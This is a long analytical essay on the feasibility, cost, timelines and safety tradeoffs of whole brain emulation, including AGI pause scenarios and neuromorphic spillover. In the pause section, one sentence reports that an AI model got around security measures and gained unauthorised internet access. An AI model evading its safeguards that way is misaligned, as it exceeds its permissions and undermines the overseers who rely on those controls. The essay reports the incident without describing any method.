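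The $4 billion estimate assumes expansion microscopy. In 2025 a team showed that this method could reveal synapses clearly enough to trace every neuron in a small sample. Their microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours, so it would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Other light microscopes already capture voxels 56 times as fast, though not yet in fine enough detail. If engineers could combine that speed with the 2025 team's way of preparing tissue, 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year. At $250,000 each, they would cost $4 billion.

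So the low estimate depends on a combination that nobody has built, and it covers only the microscopes. The project would also have to pay for technicians, chemicals and storage. Raw images of a human brain would fill about 2.4 billion terabytes. The best current compression would reduce that 128-fold, to about 19 million terabytes. Storing the compressed images for a year at $20 per terabyte per month would still cost about $4.5 billion, more than the microscopes. Each extra round of staining to identify more molecules would add to these costs.

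Tracing could cost more than any of this. At PATHFINDER's reported speed, people would spend about 18 billion hours proofreading a human brain, which would cost roughly $180 billion. Human scans become affordable only if software removes nearly all of the remaining manual work, and Schons expects it to within a few years. His budget for the first human emulation is in the tens of billions of dollars, less than his estimate for a first scan at current prices, so he must also be counting on cheaper scanning.

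### Work that is hard to hurry

A connectome can't directly show how each neuron behaves, and recording activity across a whole mammalian brain is much harder to speed up than mapping it. A complete mouse recording would need about 700 times as many measurements per second as the best microscopes can make. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, researchers' capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, a 700-fold improvement would take about 40 years. Recording has improved faster since 2008, by about a hundredfold on Zanichelli and colleagues' count, but a 700-fold improvement would still take about 24 years at that pace.

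The improvement may also stop before then. Brain tissue scatters light, so a microscope can't see far below the surface. Electrodes go deeper but damage the tissue they pass through. Some fluorescent sensors can show individual spikes, but they need light bright enough to harm the cells, which usually limits recordings to minutes. A bigger budget buys more equipment and animals but doesn't remove these limits.

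Researchers hope to get around the problem by learning how a neuron's structure determines its function. They would record neural activity and map the brain in the same small animals, work out which visible features of a neuron predict its behaviour, and use those rules to infer what they can't measure in a mammal. Schons calls the approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored", and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it needs. This may be the best use of early money, because mammalian emulation would no longer require a complete recording if the approach worked. If it fails, modellers will still have to guess how the neurons behave, even with a perfect human connectome.

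Learning is even harder to study. Synapses can change within minutes and neurons can take days or weeks to grow new branches, but a connectome shows the brain only as it was at death. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field mostly can't yet track such changes reliably.

Researchers can instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them afterwards. They can run many dishes in parallel, but the neurons still need one to three months to mature. The cost depends on how many kinds of neurons and situations they must cover. At $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what a functional model needs, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a brain.

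Validation takes time because researchers need the results of one round of tests to plan the next. Suppose a mouse emulation forgets new tasks after a week. The team must find out why, perhaps collect a type of molecular data that it had ignored, scan more mice and test again. If each round takes two years and the project needs four rounds, validation takes eight years. More money would let the team test several explanations in each round, which might reduce the number of rounds. But a team that skipped animal tests to save time could destroy a human volunteer's brain and then discover that it had failed to record something essential.

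### How the slow steps limit the total speed-up

Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much they gain by speeding up part of a task. If a fraction *p* of the time can go *k* times faster, and the rest can't go any faster, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Suppose a push could make 60% of the remaining work on emulation go ten times as fast. Of every ten years of work, six would shrink to about seven months and four would stay the same, for a total of 4.6 years. The whole project would go only 2.2 times as fast, or 2.5 times if the 60% took no time at all. The table applies other shares to the 21 years until 2048. The shares are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one.

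| Share of the work that goes ten times faster | Total speed-up | 21 years becomes | Speed-up if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 15.3 years | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 9.7 years | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.9 years | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 4 years | 10 |

To bring emulation forward from 2048 to late 2032, a push would therefore have to speed up about 80% of the remaining work tenfold. This seems unlikely because three of the seven steps depend heavily on physical limits, missing knowledge and repeated tests on animals. Schons also doubts that faster tools will speed up the whole project to the same degree. He points out that the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, and that chemistry and physics determine how long many of them take.

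Even Amdahl's law can overstate the speedup, because it assumes that the steps follow one another, and mapping and functional modelling can partly overlap. If mapping takes ten years and modelling takes fifteen, finishing the map in one year doesn't bring the emulation forward unless the modellers were waiting for it. PATHFINDER could make a mouse connectome 30 times cheaper and still have little effect on the date of the first human emulation. It will help most if cheap connectomes let researchers study many brains and so speed up the modelling too.

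### The fast plans of 2023

The speakers at the 2023 workshop disagreed widely about the timetable. One group proposed a model of the brain that would include non-neuronal cells and expected it to take 50 years. Robert McIntyre of Nectome talked about uploading a human within five years.

McIntyre thought that transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, could learn the "structural language of the brain". According to the Foresight Institute's summary of his talk, he said a project could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. That is a fortieth of even the $4 billion estimate, and about what Schons expects a project on a fly or a young fish to cost. He also wanted to experiment on simpler brains first. His five-year timeline ends in May 2028, and no one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain or emulated a fly, so the plan has almost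 no chance of succeeding on time.

David Dalrymple's plan had a longer deadline and has aged better. He chose expansion microscopy over electron microscopy, with fluorescent labels that reveal some of the receptors at each synapse. Automated machines would slice the brain and send the pieces to many microscopes working in parallel. Experiments on slices of living human brain tissue and small clusters of lab-grown neurons would show how structure relates to function. AI would then estimate the parameters the scan couldn't measure.

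Dalrymple seems to have chosen a good method. The 2025 demonstration has since shown that expansion microscopy can support detailed tracing, with accuracy close to that of electron microscopy. It also reveals gap junctions, connections that electron microscopes often miss. But Dalrymple's ten-year timeline, which ends in 2033, seems unrealistic. The sample in the demonstration was about a billionth of the volume of a human brain, and the main American mouse programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, aims only to have built the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033.

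Logan Collins of Washington University proposed expanding brain tissue and imaging it with X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright beams. He suggested that one dedicated beamline could image a human brain in about a year, though tracing neurons might require finer detail and more time. An international group called SYNAPSE had reached one cubic millimetre a minute by 2021, fast enough to cover an unexpanded human brain in a little over two years. Scans at that speed can show cells and large bundles of fibres but not synapses. Expanding the brain to four times its width would improve the resolution but multiply its volume by 64, so a scan at the same speed would take about 146 years on one beamline.

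The Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads project tried to avoid the slow steps. It proposed to film and record a mouse throughout its life, then use machine learning to find an artificial neural network that behaves the same way. When the mouse was two years old, the group would test the model by giving both the same new tasks. Finally, they would scan the mouse's connectome and compare it with the model. The group estimated the cost at about $10 million, which is far less than the final scan alone would cost.

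Such a model could arrive much sooner than a full emulation, because nobody would have to understand the neurons first. But many different networks would fit the same behaviour, which is also the weakness of the language model trained on a diary. The connectome would rule out some wrong models, and the proposed tests would show whether the model handles a few new situations, but passing them would not make it an emulation. The idea still has supporters. Foresight Institute administers a $1 million prize for progress on low-fidelity emulations, according to its *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025).

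### Money, people and organisation

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring fields are included. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that basic neuroscience has received about $500 million a year worldwide over the past two decades, although the figure depends a lot on what counts as basic. Foresight Institute gives $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology that might make AI safer, only some of which is emulation research. Even if all of that money went to emulation, it would take 20 years to reach the $100 million that Schons wants for emulating a small animal.

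The field is small, so it could grow quickly. The project to record and map a single zebrafish larva has cost more than $10 million since 2019 and required hundreds of attempts, but Schons expects later fish to be much cheaper. A funder could pay for ten at once instead of waiting for laboratories to win separate grants. Funders could also get more out of existing recordings by requiring researchers to share them. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that they thought less than 5% of the field's data was public.

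Growth would still take time, because much of the skill needed to prepare brain tissue comes from years of practice. A project can buy a hundred microscopes more easily than it can hire enough people who know how to use them. If several large projects started at once, they might spend some of their money hiring specialists away from one another.

University laboratories also aren't organised for this kind of work. Participants at the 2023 workshop complained that academia favours short-term results and sidelines risky projects, while emulation requires a large team with a common plan. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend more focused research organisations, non-profits such as E11 Bio that hire scientists and engineers to build a particular tool or data set. Such an organisation can pay people to make a microscope reliable or label a million images, work that is important to emulation but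 rarely leads to a famous paper.

The case for these organisations is plausible, but their results don't yet prove it. E11 Bio hasn't yet shown that barcodes work across a whole mouse brain. A collaboration between Harvard, Google and Janelia produced the zebrafish data, and Google made PATHFINDER, so other arrangements can work too. All of these arrangements have engineers, steady funding and a multi-year goal.

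The Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, shows how a concerted effort can go wrong. Its original goal was to simulate a whole human brain, but it never did. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. Participants at Foresight Institute's workshop called the project "credibility-damaging", and many neuroscientists still associate emulation with science fiction. The project tried to simulate a human brain before anyone had the wiring or recordings such a model would need. A new programme that promised a human emulation by 2032 could make the same mistake, and its failure might leave the field with less money than before.

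Schons and his co-authors propose a safer order, in which the field pays for a mouse emulation only after it has emulated a small animal. This puts less money at risk but takes longer, because each stage has to finish before the next gets its full budget. A funder in a hurry could start building mouse equipment while the fly project was still running, and accept that some of it might be wrong for the job.

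### Signs that emulation was speeding up

A larger simulation or a more lifelike video, such as Eon's virtual fly, would not show that emulation was getting closer any faster. These results would:

- **Proofreading.** Laboratories outside Google correct large mouse neurons in about half an hour each, instead of 40 hours, and get the same savings on tissue that PATHFINDER's developers didn't choose.
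- **A whole mouse.** BRAIN CONNECTS plans to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. A complete and usable mouse connectome by 2030 would be well ahead of that schedule, especially if a second one cost less than $50 million.
- **Function from structure.** Modellers predict how the neurons in a fish or fly will respond using only its connectome and molecular data, with no recordings from that animal. They then do the same for part of a mouse brain.
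- **Learning.** A model of a small animal learns a new task at the same speed as the real animal, makes similar mistakes and remembers it for as long.
- **Repetition.** After the first successful emulation, the same team produces another from a different individual within a year.

The results on function and learning matter most, because they concern the steps that are hardest to speed up with money. Timing also matters. Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s if the field gets the funding he wants. A programme twice as fast as his schedule would have to produce one by about 2033.

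## Would early work still pay off if AGI or a pause came first?

If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, even a well-funded push is unlikely to produce a human emulation first. Supporters of emulation have a fallback scenario in which governments halt AI development once AI is powerful enough to help with the science. Researchers would then only have to finish emulation before the pause ends, and work done today might shorten the time they need.

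In the memo, djbinder estimates that even in this case, spending money on emulation before AGI would bring very little benefit. That estimate depends mostly on guesses about how much time early work would save and how likely a suitable pause is. The benefit could be much larger if the pause lasted a decade instead of a year or two.

### How long emulation would take with AGI's help

A very capable AI could do most of the intellectual work, such as tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing the simulation software. But it couldn't much shorten the time tissue takes to absorb chemicals or neurons take to grow. djbinder estimates how long the physical work would take.

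| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Scanning at least one mouse brain, emulating it and comparing it with the animal |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging about 1.2 million blocks of tissue |

These steps mostly have to happen in order. A mouse emulation is uninformative until researchers have at least a first version of the rules that neurons follow, and a careful team wouldn't destroy a volunteer's brain before the mouse emulation worked. The ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. djbinder puts the best case at about six months, which must assume some overlap, and says the work could easily take more than twelve.

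The six-month version depends on several conditions. Two batches of neurons must be enough, one to work out the rules and one to check them. The mouse emulation must work on the first attempt, and the project needs about $10 billion of equipment. Scanning a human brain in three months instead of a year would take about 64,000 microscopes instead of 16,000. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. djbinder expects factories to build the rest while the neuron experiments are running.

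AI might replace some of those experiments with simulations of the molecules inside neurons. A simulation now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the equivalent experiment. AI could lower that cost by inventing better algorithms, but it can't make a neuron mature in a week. djbinder would still want at least one batch of real neurons to check the results. He also doubts that even a superintelligence could find a much better way to scan, because no known method can get petabytes of detail out of a living brain without damaging it.

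The estimate may be too short for the fallback scenario, because it assumes help from superintelligent AI. If governments paused development to prevent superintelligence, researchers would have to work with weaker AI. The two to four months for mouse tests also look short, because they can't reveal a fault that appears only after a year of learning. The memo's summary is more cautious than its list of steps, allowing for emulation several years after AGI but probably not several months after.

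### Why $100 million might save only nine days

djbinder estimates that $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would shorten this work by about 0.3 months, or nine days. The calculation starts with the time that the whole field's work before AGI would save, and gives the investor a share in proportion to the money.

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation by then | Investor's share of the total | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by the investor |
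|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The answer is nearly the same whether AGI or a pause comes in three years or ten. A later date gives the field more time to produce something useful, but it also makes $100 million a smaller share of the field's total funding.

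The figures for the whole field are guesses, and they largely determine the result. They are low because djbinder thinks researchers can't get far in learning how neurons change until they have AI that is close to AGI. Such an AI would also quickly surpass most earlier human work. Better proofreading tools would save hardly any time, because AGI would make proofreading almost free. A complete mouse connectome would help only if the scan had captured the right molecules, and researchers can't tell which molecules those are until they understand the rules by which neurons change.

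The best way to spend money depends on when AGI is coming. Cheaper brain mapping is valuable if AGI is decades away, but if AGI is close, it makes more sense to collect data that takes a long time to produce however clever the researchers are. For example, if a project had already spent $100 million on a million measurements of lab-grown neurons, an AI could analyse them without waiting for neurons to mature. Studies that follow learning in mice for two years would have the same advantage.

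If the data did replace one batch of neurons, $100 million would save three to ten times as much time as djbinder estimates. But if the AI found that the experimenters had measured the wrong molecules or chosen the wrong conditions, it would have to start again. Dividing the credit in proportion to spending can't reflect this difference, because it means counting every dollar as equally useful.

### When finishing earlier makes a difference

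The time saved by early work matters only if the pause ends shortly before emulations would otherwise have been ready. If the pause lasts for decades, they will be ready in time anyway, and if it collapses after two months, they will be too late even with the early work.

Suppose the pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulation takes *T* months, and early work saves Δ of them. The chance that the pause is still in force after *t* months is e^(−*ht*). Early work changes the outcome if the pause survives until month *T* − Δ but collapses before month *T*. The probability of that is

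e^(−*h*(*T* − Δ)) − e^(−*hT*).

For a small Δ, this is roughly *h*Δe^(−*hT*), where e is about 2.718. Raising *h* makes the pause more likely to collapse during those last few days if it lasts until then, but also makes it less likely to last that long. The probability is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, so that the average pause lasts as long as emulation takes. It is then about Δ/(e*T*).

With *T* = 12 and Δ = 0.3, early work would make the difference at most about 0.9% of the time. At the *h* that gives this maximum, early work that saved six months would make the difference about 24% of the time.

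| Average length of pause | Chance it lasts 12 months | Chance that saving 0.3 months matters | Chance that saving 6 months matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% | 24% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% | 2% |

These figures favor emulation because they count it as a success if the emulations exist on the day the pause collapses. If the emulations needed two more years to do useful safety research, the pause would have to last 36 months instead of 12. The chance that nine days would matter would then be at most 0.3%.

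The constant chance of collapse is another simplification, since a pause might have a fixed end date or become harder to enforce as computer chips get cheaper. The formula also leaves out the possible effect of early work on whether a pause happens. Governments might be more willing to stop AI development if they could see a safe way to resume it.

### From time saved to risk reduced

To value the nine days, djbinder multiplies the 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety by a 10% chance that, if so, international politics permits a pause. This gives a 1% chance of the right kind of pause. In that case, having emulations before the pause ends would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, a figure djbinder calls "reasonable and generous".

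The chance that the nine days make the difference is about 0.3%. This is a third of the maximum, because the pause probably won't have the ideal length. The whole estimate is

0.01 × 0.003 × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points.

So $100 million would lower the risk by about three in a million, which djbinder expresses as 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars.

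Spending $1 billion would not buy 0.3 basis points, though. The memo's rate falls from 1.5 basis points per billion dollars for a $10 million investment to 0.05 for a $1 billion investment, partly because such a small field can't absorb that much money quickly. djbinder thinks $10 million might be worth spending, but larger investments probably aren't cost-effective.

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, lowering its probability by three in a million would save 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,200 each. The objection to spending the money on emulation is that it might do more good elsewhere in AI safety.

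The next table shows how the estimate changes with its assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| The pause has the ideal average length | 0.9 |
| The right kind of pause has a 10% chance instead of 1% | 3 |
| $100 million saves six months, and the average pause lasts a year | 24 |
| The same six months cost $1 billion | 2.4 |
| $100 million saves six months, the average pause lasts a year, and the right kind of pause has a 10% chance | 240 |

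The payoff from early work depends most on how much time it saves. To come close to the higher figures, early work would have to cut months from the slowest step, learning how neurons behave, and do so cheaply. By the memo's estimate, even the whole field would save only three months with twenty years and $3 billion.

### How likely is a long pause?

Since djbinder posted the memo, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for slower progress. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. That month OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.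 On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January at the earliest.

Anthropic's delay is much weaker than the halt the fallback requires. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, although Amodei has promised to extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January. Outsiders also can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

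Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. The forecaster Eli Lifland modelled these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In his model, the six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, puts off the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

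Even that delay is shorter than djbinder's six-month best case for emulation. It would also come too early, adding a few months before AGI, when emulation still needs decades, instead of pausing AI development once AI could help finish emulation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he wants a regulator to be able to block dangerous training runs, which could lead to a long halt if safety research fell behind.

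OpenAI's proposal is closer to what emulation would need. The company wants to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve and "as human capabilities grow", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If every developer obeyed such limits, AI might stay near human level for years while scientists used it for other research. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The company hasn't said how governments should enforce the limits or what would happen to a developer that broke them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

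According to the same article, President Trump is sceptical of calls to slow down, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagrees with them. Rival companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break competition law. Politics could become more favourable, since Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and says calls for restrictions are growing. But a law that covered only American companies would not be enough for a long pause. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement.

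The events of 2026 make a pause more likely than it looked when djbinder wrote the memo, and someone might reasonably raise the 10% chance to 20 or 30%. The estimate would then be between 0.6 and 0.9 basis points per billion dollars, a much smaller change than saving several months would make.

### What a ten-year pause would change

Some AI forecasters want a much longer delay. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, but does not predict, that the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan relies on a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026) in which companies in several countries continue to improve AI slowly and safely, so increasingly capable AI would be available during the delay.

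Early work on emulation could matter much more during a delay like this. Suppose that in 2030 a human emulation is still 18 years away at the present pace, and that AI well short of superintelligence doubles the pace. Researchers would finish in 2039, a year before superintelligence. If a push in the late 2020s had already put the field two years ahead, they would finish in 2038, and the emulations would have two years to work before superintelligence instead of one.

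The formula gives a similar result when the end date is uncertain. If *T* is nine years and early work saves one year, that work makes the difference up to about 4% of the time, compared with 0.3% in djbinder's estimate. Putting the field two years ahead would probably cost much more than $100 million, so the value per dollar wouldn't rise as much. If emulation is due in 2068 instead of 2048, doubling the pace from 2030 would bring it forward only to 2049, nine years too late.

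The slowdown would also have to permit emulation research. The thousands of advanced chips needed for one emulation could also train or run powerful AI, so inspectors would have to tell the two uses apart. Negotiators would have to decide whether an emulation that thinks five times as fast as a person counts as one of the systems the agreement is meant to prevent.

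## Would a push for emulation bring AGI sooner?

A push for emulation would probably bring AGI sooner, though a small programme would have little effect. The most detailed estimate is that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by less than a day. A push big enough to produce a human emulation might bring it forward by several months, or by years if researchers discovered something about the brain that AI developers had been missing. The workshop's third condition is that speeding up emulation brings no other risks, and the main objection under that condition is that it would hasten AGI.

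### Why part of a brain may be enough

An emulation has to reproduce everything that makes someone the person they are, while an AI developer can copy only the parts of the brain that are useful. If researchers worked out how the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns a new concept from two or three examples, they would still be a long way from emulating anybody, because they would still have to reproduce the person's wiring and the circuits that produce emotions. But an AI company could program the same learning rule into an ordinary neural network. The result would be neuromorphic AI, which might be far more capable than today's systems but would not have any person's memories, affections or conscience.

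In 2014, Bostrom thought a crude emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, would come before a faithful one. He wrote that the research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation.

Eth compared the safety of the three routes to AGI in 2017.

| Route | What developers must understand | Human values from the start? | Eth's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
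| AGI built from scratch | Algorithms for intelligence | No | In between |
| Neuromorphic AGI | General principles of the brain | No | Least safe |
| Emulation | Details of one particular brain | Yes, if the copy is good | Safest |

Eth plots safety against similarity to a human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first, because a somewhat brain-like system is messy and therefore hard to align with any chosen values. It rises steeply at the end, because a very close copy inherits human compassion as well as the messiness. A programme that aims for emulation and stops halfway may leave the world with the least safe kind of system. So Eth supports speeding up emulation only if this doesn't make neuromorphic AGI more likely to come first.

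The left side of the curve rests on an outdated assumption. Eth expected programmers to design AGI from scratch in a fairly orderly way, but companies now train enormous networks whose workings they only partly understand. Neuromorphic AI may be no messier than these networks. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, considers it unclear which would be more dangerous. If the two are about equally dangerous, spillover does harm mainly by giving people less time to prepare.

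### The case that partial success does harm

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the LessWrong post mentioned earlier, argues that solving the whole problem would be great but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of it would be "quite bad". The percentages are illustrative, and the argument has four steps:

1. Some parts of the brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers will succeed with some of them long before the rest.
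2. Some of those parts help to make people intelligent, so a partial emulation can be powerful.
3. AI companies are better than emulation researchers at finding uses for such a thing.
4. A project is much more likely to get stuck in the middle than to jump from nothing to a finished emulation.

A partial emulation could be as small as an accurate long-term model of one neuron, or it could be an emulated mouse. An emulated mouse is not dangerous, but the post raises the concern that somebody could enlarge its cortex many times over and train the result the way companies train AI now. Careful emulation researchers want to test their methods on mice before they scan a person, so they would create this opportunity years before they had a human emulation.

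The post also warns against using machine learning to fill gaps in what researchers know. Training a component that works is easier than training one that works the way the human version does. A project that took this shortcut might produce something that resembles a person for 30 seconds and then gradually becomes alien as its artificial learning rules take over. The project would also have shown AI companies how to combine pieces of a brain with their own methods.

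A project could try to avoid the danger by copying only the brain's fast electrical signalling and leaving out how it learns. But an emulation that can't learn couldn't do safety research. The author thinks this conflict arises because the abilities that would make an emulation useful are the ones AI companies would want.

Some readers replied that leaks hardly matter because AI companies are improving their systems quickly anyway. The author answers that the emulation plan assumes a human mind can do something important that AI can't. If so, researchers will have put at least part of that ability into a computer before the emulation is finished. This answer works well against people who want emulations for their intelligence, but is weaker against those who want them because they trust a particular person, since AI companies can't use that person's honesty to make their systems more capable.

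Another reader pointed out that AI developers can already inspect every connection and activation in a language model but still have no theory of how it thinks. A complete brain scan might be just as hard to learn from. This is a good reason to doubt that brain maps will quickly reveal new algorithms, though a company could train a copied circuit without understanding it.

Companies are already looking for useful ideas in the brain. Flourish, a start-up that develops brain-inspired AI, raised $500 million in June, about a fifth of it from the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Its stated aim is AI that uses much less power than language models. So at least one well-funded company could use a discovery about how brains compute. Because Flourish exists, some of this research will also happen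 even without a push for emulation, so the push would be responsible for less of the harm.

### Maps of drives and theories of learning

Byrnes mostly agrees that a project to build a true human emulation would do harm, but he thinks some of the research it needs would be good for safety. He distinguishes two sets of brain regions. The cortex and a few other large regions run general learning algorithms, which he regards as the source of human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem, small regions deep in the brain, contain innate drives such as hunger, fear of pain and the social feelings that underlie morality.

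The division resembles one in reinforcement learning, where one part of a program calculates a reward and another learns to get more of it. Developers can build a very capable system around almost any reward. Knowing how the brain produces compassion would therefore do little to make AI more capable, but it might help developers who want an AI to care about people. Byrnes wants researchers to understand the drives first and the learning algorithms much later. He fears the reverse will happen, because neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms mostly work on the learning regions.

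Wiring maps should help researchers understand the brain's drives more than its learning. In the cortex, a connectome mainly records what an animal has already learned, much as the trained parameters of a neural network do. The cortex also repeats similar circuits, so mapping all of it adds little to what small samples have shown. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain a few thousand small groups of neurons with different jobs. Byrnes says researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, a rate at which finishing would take centuries. Researchers could use a wiring map to choose which groups to study first.

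Marblestone and Payne's proposal, *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, would put his idea into practice. They ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are fiercely territorial and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Comparing the maps might show which circuits make some animals more sociable than others. In the fourth year, the project would invite AI safety researchers to search the maps for such circuits.

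The plan also shows how hard it is to keep the two kinds of research apart. It calls for mapping whole brains, including the cortex, and publishing everything. Its last year includes a workshop with American defence and intelligence agencies to plan "brain-inspired neuromorphic spin-offs". Marblestone and Payne also suggest that the wiring could guide the design of energy-efficient chips. Such chips could make AI cheaper to run, though they would not provide a new learning algorithm.

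The drives themselves may also be useful to AI companies. According to Marblestone and Payne, reward circuits keep an animal's short-term behaviour in line with its long-term goals. AI companies would like their agents' behaviour on long tasks to stay in line with long-term goals too, whatever those goals are.

Software built for brain mapping can also help AI. Google built TensorStore to handle huge sets of brain images, and Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports that machine-learning developers now use it widely. This spillover is probably minor, because large AI companies can write their own storage software.

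Byrnes's distinction seems to be a sound guide to which neuroscience to fund. It is a weaker defense of emulation, because emulation needs the learning rules as well as the wiring. He accepts that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it also understands it well enough to build brain-like AGI. He hopes that complete human wiring maps will already exist by the time anyone has that understanding. Emulation could then arrive at about the same time as brain-like AGI, or a year or two earlier with enough effort and luck.

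### How much has AI owed to neuroscience?

People who study both AI and neuroscience often say that AI has drawn heavily on neuroscience. *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) traces this influence to a mathematical model of a neuron and to the perceptron of 1958, a machine that learned by adjusting the connection strengths of its artificial neurons. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) adds reinforcement learning, which grew out of research on how animals learn from rewards. Programs that combined reinforcement learning with neural networks beat the best human players at the board game Go. According to *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), breakthroughs in neuroscience "in large part enabled" the advances in deep learning.

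The memo by djbinder reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It sorts 20 important innovations in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience.

| Influence of neuroscience | Number | Examples | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | Neural networks, and networks that process images in layers | 1989 |
| Weak | 5 | Reinforcement learning from predicted rewards, attention | 2014 |
| None | 13 | Backpropagation, transformers, training on human feedback | 2022 |

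A neuroscientist might classify several entries differently. A count also treats all innovations as equally important, even though the other 19 build on the idea of a neural network. But the dates are hard to dispute. Some of AI's founding ideas came from neuroscience, and it is difficult to find a comparable contribution from the past decade.

AI can evidently advance quickly without much help from neuroscience. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which calls for closer ties between the two fields, says that most AI engineers don't know what neuroscience has to offer. It also says that NeurIPS, a leading conference that once covered both fields, is now almost entirely about machine learning. AI made enormous progress while that shift took place.

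Engineers often defend their lack of interest in the brain by saying that nobody studies birds to build better planes. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* answers that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that AI developers want to match human abilities, whereas aircraft designers have never needed to match a bird's. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that brains could be worth studying.

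Reinforcement learning, one of the useful ideas in AI, did not require a connectome. It came from experiments on animal behaviour and from mathematics, and its main algorithm existed for almost a decade before neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons seem to work in a similar way. In recent years, much of the help between the two fields has gone from AI to neuroscience. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who study brain wiring, expect AI to drive much of the further progress in their field.

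The recent lack of spillover may still be a poor guide to what a successful push would do. According to the LessWrong post, neuroscience is hard and hasn't yet got very far, so AI companies have found little in it to use. *The brain as a blueprint* lists recent discoveries that AI researchers have hardly tried using, including a new form of plasticity and the circuits formed by inhibitory neurons. Emulation researchers would have to understand both in detail.

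### Why $100 million comes to less than a day

djbinder's estimate of the spillover multiplies two numbers. The first is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, which the memo puts at 3%. The second is the size of the investment compared with a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. The memo puts this at 7% for $100 million, which implies that the world spends about $1.4 billion a year. The result is

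0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days = about 0.8 days.

The memo's low and high assumptions give 0.2 and 4 days.

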